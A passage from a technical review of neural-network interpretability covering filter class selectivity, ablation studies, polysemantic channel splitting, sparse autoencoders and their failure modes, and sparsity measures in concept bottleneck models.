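Some of these losses are large relative to the original error rate. For VGG-16 recognising one animal, the error rate more than tripled, from 1.3 to 4.6 per cent. Accuracy fell in all 12 of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons of this kind. Varshneya and colleagues write that their method reduces accuracy by less than 1 per cent in each case, but both of their ImageNet networks lost 1.2 points.

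Some of the gains are also less certain than they look. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so chance can easily move accuracy by 0.2 points. When the networks had to tell several animals apart, Zhang and colleagues found higher accuracy in all eight comparisons, by as much as eight points, and they suggest that clear filters early in training make later learning easier. But their modified networks also have an extra convolutional layer, which could account for some of the improvement. For the task with 30 animals, they average the accuracy of 30 yes-or-no answers per image. A network that always answered "no" would score 96.7 per cent, and the ordinary VGG-M, a smaller relative of VGG-16, scored only 96.73.

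Making filters less alike is a different goal from making them selective, and it can raise accuracy. The penalty in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* does not tie a filter to one class or concept, but it increased the number of filters that match a concept and raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.3 to 78.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains in accuracy to less redundancy among the filters.

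### Removing selective units

If ordinary networks rely on selective filters, examining those filters should reveal how the networks reach their answers. Researchers have tested whether networks rely on them by ablation, switching off units in a trained network and measuring how much performance drops, but their conclusions conflict.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used ablation and other techniques in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* and found that networks with more class-selective units did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a selective unit does harm recognition of particular classes but can improve recognition of others, leaving overall accuracy about the same.

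These findings are compatible, because overall accuracy is a poor way to detect damage to one class. In a network with 365 equally common classes, a 50-point drop in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. But the second study also found that the damaged class was not always the one for which the removed unit was selective, so a unit's selectivity is an unreliable guide to what the network uses it for.

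In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that some units mattered to most classes, some only to specific classes and some to none. They also found that several units sometimes represented the same feature. Removing one of these units does little harm even if the feature is essential. Amjad and colleagues (2018) got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but when they removed many units one after another, their results suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

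Researchers have also used selective units to steer networks. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites two such studies from 2019, one on machine translation and one on image generation. These studies show that a selective unit can affect the output, but not that a network needs such units. Ablation can't show that either, because the network's other weights were trained with the removed unit in place.

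### Training with more or less selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos avoided this limitation by changing how selective the filters became during training. For each filter, they average the activation map over all positions and then over all the images of a class. The class selectivity index is

SI = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max)

where μmax is the average for the class that activates the filter most and μ−max is the average over all the other classes. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If a filter's average is 3 for dogs and 1 for the other classes, the index is 2 / 4 = 0.5. It is 0 for a filter that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a filter that responds to only one.

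They average the index over the filters in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, and include the result in the loss:

loss = classification error − α × (average SI)

A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. For each index value, the third column shows how many times more strongly a filter responds to its top class than to the others.

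| α | Average SI | Favourite class relative to the others | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 2.1 times | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 1.3 times | no significant difference from α = 0 |

Ordinary training therefore produced more selectivity than was best for accuracy. However, accuracy fell increasingly as the selectivity index dropped below about 0.10. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but Leavitt and Morcos could reduce the index 2.5-fold without losing any accuracy and about 20-fold while losing around 2 per cent. A version of VGG16 lost 0.5 per cent when they reduced the index fivefold.

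Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all the networks. In ResNet-18, the drop was significant even at the smallest value they tested, α = 0.1, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. A filter could get a high selectivity index by being inactive on almost every image, which would leave most of the layer unused. They checked for this and found that most filters were still active on at least 80 per cent of images at a setting where accuracy had already fallen.

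This seems to contradict the results for class-specific gates, which raised selectivity in the same type of network on the same images, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with no apparent loss of accuracy. The gates affect only the last convolutional layer, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied their term to only the last three layers. It may matter more that the gates let classes share some filters. In networks trained with gates, each class typically had about six filters to itself, and about four more were shared by several classes. The gates may also have raised selectivity by less, but the two papers measure it differently, so we can't tell from their figures.

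### Whether selectivity moved to other directions

Training with a penalty on selective filters could merely rotate the layer, without making the network any less selective. Directions that combine many filters would then respond to single classes, even though no individual filter did. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways.

They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of units that match best between two layers. The resulting distance does not change when one layer is rotated, so if the penalty had only rotated the layers, a penalised network should have been about as close to an ordinary network as to another penalised one. Penalised networks were instead further from ordinary networks than from each other at every setting except the weakest one for ResNet-18, and the gap grew with the strength of the penalty. This rules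 out a simple rotation, but it doesn't show that the layers became less selective.

The more direct test was to search each layer for the rotation that made its units most selective. In most layers, the best index found fell as the penalty increased, so those layers had lost selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, however, where researchers most often look for object detectors, the best index hardly changed, so selectivity there may have moved to other directions. The search also considered only perpendicular directions, so it could miss classes stored along overlapping ones, as in superposition.

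### Readable without being necessary

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that researchers should be cautious about treating single units as representative of how a network works. Their experiments support this for normally trained networks. If a network can classify images just as well with far less selective filters, selective filters may not be the main reason a normally trained network works.

Selective filters can make a network easier to read even if it would perform just as well without them. A program runs just as well with meaningless variable names, but programmers still prefer meaningful ones. Leavitt and Morcos measured how selectivity affects accuracy but did not test whether it helps people understand the networks. Whether a loss of one or two points of accuracy is acceptable depends on the application. A hospital might accept it for a network that its doctors could check, but none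 of the four training methods comes with evidence that they could, because none was evaluated by testing how well people predict what the new filters do.

The class selectivity index is also a poor measure of the number of concepts per filter. A filter for wheels responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it has a low index even though it detects one concept. Penalising selectivity could leave this filter unchanged and still change others. A filter that responds to both white fur and ice might be active almost only on polar bears, and would then have a high index despite detecting two concepts. Zhang and colleagues' loss has the same bias towards classes. It discourages a filter from detecting the legs of both horses and cows, although "leg" is a single concept. They suggest parts shared between categories as a subject for future work.

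With many classes, the index can't be used to distinguish a filter with one favourite class from a filter with several. Suppose a filter in a network with 200 classes has an average activation of 3 for its favourite classes and 1 for all the others.

| Number of favourite classes | SI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.47 |

A filter for dogs and trucks thus gets practically the same index as a filter for dogs alone. The drop in accuracy when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded a high index therefore does not measure how much accuracy a network loses when its filters respond to fewer concepts. Running Network Dissection on their networks at several values of α would show whether the number of concepts per filter changes with the index.

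## Replacing filters with learned sparse features

A researcher who finds a filter that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers can interpret the network through something other than its filters, without retraining it or changing its behaviour. Researchers have split filters into parts, learned new features that combine many filters, and built models whose decisions rest on a few named concepts. These methods all aim for sparsity, but they differ in which quantity they keep small.

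### Splitting a filter

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide a filter with two concepts into separate filters, without changing the network's output. They find such filters in four steps:

1. For each class, estimate how much each filter contributes to the class score, by multiplying the filter's activation by the rate at which the score changes with it. A filter is relevant to the class if its share of the total is high enough on enough of the class's training images.
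2. Keep the filters that are relevant to at least two classes.
3. For each of these classes, list how much every filter in the previous layer contributes to the chosen filter on average.
4. Compare two classes' lists by cosine similarity. If it is below 0.5, the filter counts as polysemantic for those classes.

The last step separates shared concepts from unrelated ones. Two breeds of dog should activate a filter through much the same earlier filters, but clocks and cauliflowers should activate it through different ones. In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, filter 1660 was relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a similarity of 0.47. This is close to the cut-off, and the filter would have counted as monosemantic if the cut-off had been 0.45.

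To split a filter, Hesse and colleagues copy its incoming weights and delete different ones from each copy. Suppose a filter adds up three earlier filters:

filter = 0.8 × digits + 0.7 × florets + 0.1 × edges

The new filters are

part 1 = 0.8 × digits + 0.1 × edges

part 2 = 0.7 × florets + 0.1 × edges

remainder = 0.1 × edges

Part 1 plus part 2 minus the remainder equals the original filter, so the rest of the network receives the same values as before.

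They tested every polysemantic filter they found in that layer on new images of its two classes. On average, each part had 114 or 125 per cent of the original activation for its own class, and −9 or −21 per cent for the other. The remainder was close to zero. The parts therefore separate the two classes well, but the test included no other images. If a filter also responds to a third concept, both parts also respond to it.

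Splitting also changes the number of concepts per filter without changing what the network computes. A filter with two concepts becomes three filters, one for each concept and a remainder with none, so the average falls from 2 to 0.67.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder replaces all of a layer's filters at once, and nobody has to say which classes to separate. It turns the layer's activations x into a longer list of feature activities z, and then reconstructs x from z:

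z = TopK(ReLU(E(x − b) + c))

x′ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are lists of constants. TopK keeps the K largest activities and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. Earlier versions replace TopK with an L1 penalty on the activities, which also shrinks them. Each column of D is the direction of one feature in the original layer. Nothing in this training makes the directions sparse, so a feature can draw on every filter.

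The sparsity of an autoencoder is the number of features active per image, not the number of concepts per feature. If 20 features are active per image, the same feature can be among the 20 for a photograph of a dog and the 20 for a photograph of a truck. Both images then have a sparse code, although the feature is polysemantic.

The two numbers are still related, because K and the number of features together determine how often the average feature is active. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) train autoencoders with 8,192 features on the outputs of three vision transformers. At K = 32, the average feature is active on 32 / 8,192, or 0.4 per cent, of images, which is about 195 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each class has only 50 of these images, so the average feature must be active on images from at least four classes, even if it detects one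 thing perfectly.

### Whether more sparsity gives clearer features

Pach and colleagues (2025) propose a widely used score for the clarity of a feature in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Like the clarity score in SemanticLens, their MonoSemanticity score averages the similarity between pairs of images, but a pair counts for more if the feature is strongly active on both:

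score = sum of (aₙ × aₘ × similarity of images n and m) / sum of (aₙ × aₘ)

Here aₙ is the feature's activity on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a separate network, usually DINOv2, supplies the similarities. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. A feature active on 1 per cent of images could then score at most about 0.0001, but the paper reports scores of up to 1.00, so the actual calculation probably uses the total weight.)

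In a study with 71 people and 1,000 pairs of features, participants saw the 16 images that most activated each feature and chose the more focused set. They agreed with the score in 56 per cent of cases when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and in over 90 per cent when the scores differed most.

Pach and colleagues then varied K for autoencoders trained on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder:

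| Active features per image (K) | Variance reconstructed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |
| Original units | – | 0.01 |

More sparsity gives higher scores and worse reconstruction. At K = 1, the autoencoder sorts the images into groups, one per feature. Images in the same group look alike, as expected, but this code misses more than two-thirds of the variance in the layer.

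The original units score lower than the learned features partly because they are active more often. An ordinary unit has some activity on every image, so after rescaling, most images get a middling value and all pairs count about equally. The score is then close to the average similarity of two random images, whatever the unit's strongest images show. The units' scores fit this explanation, since they averaged 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only about 0.0002. A comparison that used only the strongest images would be fairer.

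Adding features has a less consistent effect than lowering K. With K = 20, the average score for one type of autoencoder rose from 0.16 to 0.23 as the number of features grew from one to four times the layer's width, then fell to 0.13 at 64 times. The best single feature at that size reached 1.00. A larger set is more likely to include an extreme score, so the best feature is a poor guide to the rest.

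Jacquier and colleagues found the same effect of K in other networks. The table shows their results for a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Class purity is the share of images activating a feature that belong to the most common class among them. The last column gives the highest purity possible if all 8,192 features were active equally often.

| K | Variance reconstructed | MonoSemanticity score | Class purity | Highest purity with equal activity |
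|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 78% | 0.35 | 0.244 | 0.256 |
| 64 | 81% | 0.24 | 0.127 | 0.128 |
| 128 | 84% | 0.16 | 0.065 | 0.064 |

Purity halves whenever K doubles, almost exactly as the arithmetic predicts. Much of sparsity's apparent benefit on this measure may therefore come from features being active on fewer images. Like the class selectivity index, purity also penalizes features for things many classes share, such as wheels. The score fell less for CLIP, from 0.50 to 0.42, and only from 0.59 to 0.56 for SigLIP2, a similar model.

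The number of active features does not fully determine how clear they are. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on the activations that TopK was about to discard, which discourages a feature from being weakly active on images where it isn't needed. With the number of active features per image held at K = 32, the penalty raised the transformer's score from 0.35 to 0.47 and its purity from 0.24 to 0.38, while reconstruction stayed about the same.

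### Too few active features

The smallest K that gives an acceptable reconstruction may not give the clearest features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder limited to fewer features than an input contains can reconstruct it better by mixing concepts that occur together.

Suppose that 80 per cent of images with a dog also show grass, that the two concepts are represented by perpendicular unit vectors, and that the autoencoder can use only one feature per image. A pure dog feature leaves the grass unexplained, which gives a squared error of 1 on 80 per cent of these images and 0 on the rest, or 0.8 on average. A feature halfway between dog and grass gives no error on images with both and an error of 0.5 on images with only a dog. Its average error is 0.1, so training favours the mixed feature.

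Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder that used 11 features at a time learned all 50 correctly. One that used only 5 at a time mixed correlated features together, which affected every feature it learned. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit, so selecting for lower error would have favored the wrong features.

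Concepts that tend not to occur together cause a similar problem, because the mixed feature contains a negative amount of the other concept. For example, a feature for French poetry might include a little "not Harry Potter". An autoencoder with 18 features also mixed some of them but still learned many correctly. Training worked well when it started with too many active features and reduced the number along the way, but starting with too few left lasting errors.

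The true number of active features is unknown in a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the setting at which the features' directions overlap least, measured by the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs. On artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the correct number. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, the method selected about the same setting that gave the best results on sparse probing. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use have too few active features.

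This seems to contradict Pach and colleagues, whose scores kept rising as K fell to 1. The two results are compatible if their MonoSemanticity score can't detect this kind of mixing. A feature that combines dogs and grass is most active on photographs of dogs on grass, which look alike, so it gets a high score. The score penalises a feature for combining dogs with trucks, but probably not for combining concepts that usually appear together. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor a separate network to judge similarity. Correlated concepts could be a problem for any score based only on which images activate a feature.

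### Absorbed features and untrained networks

Barez and colleagues list several other failure modes of sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features, features that change with the random starting weights, and feature absorption. Absorption can occur when one concept contains another. Every dog is an animal, so the code for an image of a dog should use both an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature. If each has an activity of 1, the L1 penalty is 2. The autoencoder can instead learn a dog feature that points halfway between the two original directions. That feature alone, with an activity of 1.41, reconstructs the image perfectly and reduces the penalty to 1.41, while the animal feature stays off.

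The result is sparser and no less accurate, but the "animal" feature now responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. Someone who looks at the images that activate it most strongly would see only animals and would probably name it "animal". They would notice that dogs are missing only if they also checked animal images that don't activate it.

A feature can also be clear without the network having learned it. Hesse and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) among the challenges for this approach. Monosemanticity scores therefore need the same untrained-network baseline as counts of concepts per filter.

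### SpLiCE: describing an image with a few words

The features of an autoencoder have no names until someone looks at them. SpLiCE (sparse linear concept embeddings), which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this step by starting from words. CLIP turns both images and text into vectors in a shared space, so every word already has a direction. SpLiCE looks for weights w that minimise

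squared difference between the image vector and (w₁ × "dog" + w₂ × "grass" + …) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The penalty makes most weights zero, and the words with nonzero weights form the description. A photograph might be described as 0.5 × "dog" + 0.3 × "grass" + 0.1 × "ball".

In SpLiCE, the count is again the number of concepts per image. The vector for "dog" can use every unit in CLIP's output, so SpLiCE doesn't make the concept vectors sparse or the units selective. It is also limited by its word list. If the list has no word for a pattern, SpLiCE must represent the pattern as a mixture of other words or leave it out.

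Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) apply SpLiCE to vectors that represent places on Earth in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*. They use a list of 2,000 common nouns from captions of satellite images and set the sparsity penalty so that about 5 to 20 words remain for each place. For most of the location encoders, they first train a matching text encoder, because SpLiCE needs words and data in the same space. They also subtract each set's average from its vectors, since even CLIP's images and texts don't line up fully.

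Some of the highest-scoring features from sparse autoencoders trained on the same vectors combine different things from one region. One feature responds to both farmland and deserts in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. One would expect such mixtures when concepts occur together.

Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, object that SpLiCE has no groups of related directions, so its explanations apply only to individual images. Their method gives each labelled concept several directions and represents it as a non-negative combination of them, so the "animal" part of an image can differ between a dog and a cat. In their tests, searching by one such part found images with the chosen concept better than searching by the whole vector. It also helped with finer distinctions that were not labelled in training.

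### Concepts that need several dimensions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, make a more general case for groups. They argue that a single direction is too simple for many visual concepts, because it can represent only how much of something is present. A curve also has an orientation, which varies continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn. The natural shape for it is a circle, and a circle needs two dimensions:

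curve at angle θ = cos θ × direction 1 + sin θ × direction 2

An ordinary autoencoder has to represent the circle with separate features for different angles. Each feature may look monosemantic, but a reader sees eight or more unrelated detectors instead of the network's single concept with an adjustable angle.

Fel and colleagues group the directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. One version computes the norm of each block's activities, keeps the K blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. All the activities in an active block can be non-zero, so the code is sparse in which concepts are present but not in the details of each one. Rotating the directions inside a block changes neither the block's norm nor the reconstruction, so a single direction has no meaning of its own and a count of concepts per direction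 would be arbitrary.

They first tested three versions on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape's contribution, out of a possible 99 per cent. A standard TopK autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent.

The block method's large advantage is unsurprising because the data follow its assumptions. Some of the advantage may also come from the scoring, which matches each shape to one block. If the standard autoencoder's "block" is a single direction, it can capture at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle and a third for an evenly covered sphere. Several of the autoencoder's features together might capture much more.

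In DINOv3, a recent vision model, blocks of directions described the activations more compactly than single directions did. The recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions, and some represented lighting and shadows rather than objects. In InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, Fel and colleagues found that well-known curve-detecting units all read from one continuous set of curves.

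The curve detectors are a problem for both sparsity claims. Each would have a count of one for the label "curve", which is good according to claim (b). But the concept uses many filters, which is bad according to claim (a), and each filter shows only part of it. If curves vary along a circle, reducing the concept to a single filter would lose their orientation.

### Counting the concepts behind a decision

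The final layer of a concept bottleneck model combines named concepts into class scores, so researchers can also count how many concepts a decision uses. The 2024 VLG-CBM paper introduced a measure of this called the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class in that layer.

NEC has a drawback when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts. A class such as "pineapple" may need different concepts for a peeled fruit and one in a field, although any single photograph needs only a few of them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* therefore counts concepts separately for each image. For each class, the number of contributing concepts (NCC) is calculated as follows:

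1. Multiply each concept's score by its weight for the class, and ignore the sign. This is the concept's contribution.
2. Sort the contributions from largest to smallest.
3. Count how many are needed to reach 95 per cent of the total.

The NCC is the number of concepts needed to reach 95% of the total contribution, averaged over all images and classes. Suppose five concepts contribute 3.0, 1.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to a class. The total is 5.0, so the target is 4.75. The first two concepts add up to 4.5 and the first three to 4.8, so the NCC is 3. The NEC is 5 because all five weights are non-zero.

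Making the final layer sparse usually lowers accuracy. Label-Free CBM (Oikarinen, Das et al., 2023) reached 71.95 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with a sparse final layer and 74.09 per cent with a dense one. The newer comparison sets a stricter limit of five contributing concepts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
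| Label-Free CBM, NCC of 5 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| Mechanistic CBM, NCC of 5 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |

Mechanistic CBM, the paper's method, trains a sparse autoencoder on the ordinary network, then uses GPT-4.1 to name each feature from example images and label about 1,000 images per concept. A new detector then learns each concept from these labels. The method doesn't use the autoencoder's features directly as the bottleneck, because a name is only a guess about what a feature does. ImageNet needed 2,648 concepts, which cost about $0.16 each to name and label, or roughly $420 in total.

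The smaller loss in accuracy suggests that much of the earlier loss came from the choice of concepts. Label-Free CBM gets its concepts from a language model, so some of them may be things that the network can't detect or doesn't use. The new method still loses 4 points on ImageNet and almost 7 on skin lesions.

### Sparse, accurate and wrong

A short list of concepts is useful only if the concepts mean what their names suggest. The same paper tests this by replacing the concept names with random words. With random words, the original VLG-CBM still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy on the bird dataset at an NCC of about 1.5.

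This happened because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes and labels it only on images of those classes. Learning the concept is then almost the same as learning the class, whatever the concept is called. This is called information leakage, in which the concept layer carries information about the answer that is unrelated to the concepts' meaning. When the researchers labelled every concept on all images, accuracy dropped and real concepts did slightly better than random words at low NCC.

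Mechanistic CBM did clearly better with real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5. At an NCC of about 10 or more, the difference mostly disappeared. Sparsity therefore limits leakage, but a low NCC doesn't prove there is no leakage.

*Clarity* adds a direct check of the concepts to the measure. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Sparsity** is the share of concepts that are inactive on an image.
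- **Precision** is the share of active concepts that people have labelled as present.
- **Accuracy** is the share of images the model classifies correctly.

The Clarity score is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy, 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy), so it is low if any of the three is low. The table shows three models for the bird dataset, which has 312 labelled attributes. The number of active concepts is calculated from the reported sparsity.

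| Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Active concepts per image | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, weaker sparsity | 83.2% | 51 | 15% | 0.33 |
| CLIP, stronger sparsity | 68.8% | 8 | 18% | 0.37 |
| Detector trained on labels | 77.5% | 11 | 54% | 0.72 |

The most accurate model lists 51 concepts per bird, of which about eight are correct. The sparsest lists eight, of which one or two are correct. The paper's two example birds have 28 and 30 labelled attributes, so picking attributes at random would give a precision of about 9 per cent. Making the CLIP-based model sparser shortens its explanations but barely improves their precision. Training the detectors on labels helps much more. Both this training and the Clarity score require a dataset in which people have marked every concept.

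The paper also reports a study in which 50 people saw the active concepts for 30 images and rated how likely the model was to be right. Across models, the average rating correlated at 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision, 0.63 with sparsity and −0.47 with the models' actual accuracy. The reported p-values imply that only eight models went into these correlations, so the small advantage of Clarity over precision could easily be due to chance. Leaving sparsity out of the Clarity score gave the same correlation, so there is little sign that the length of the concept list affected people's trust once the concepts were correct.
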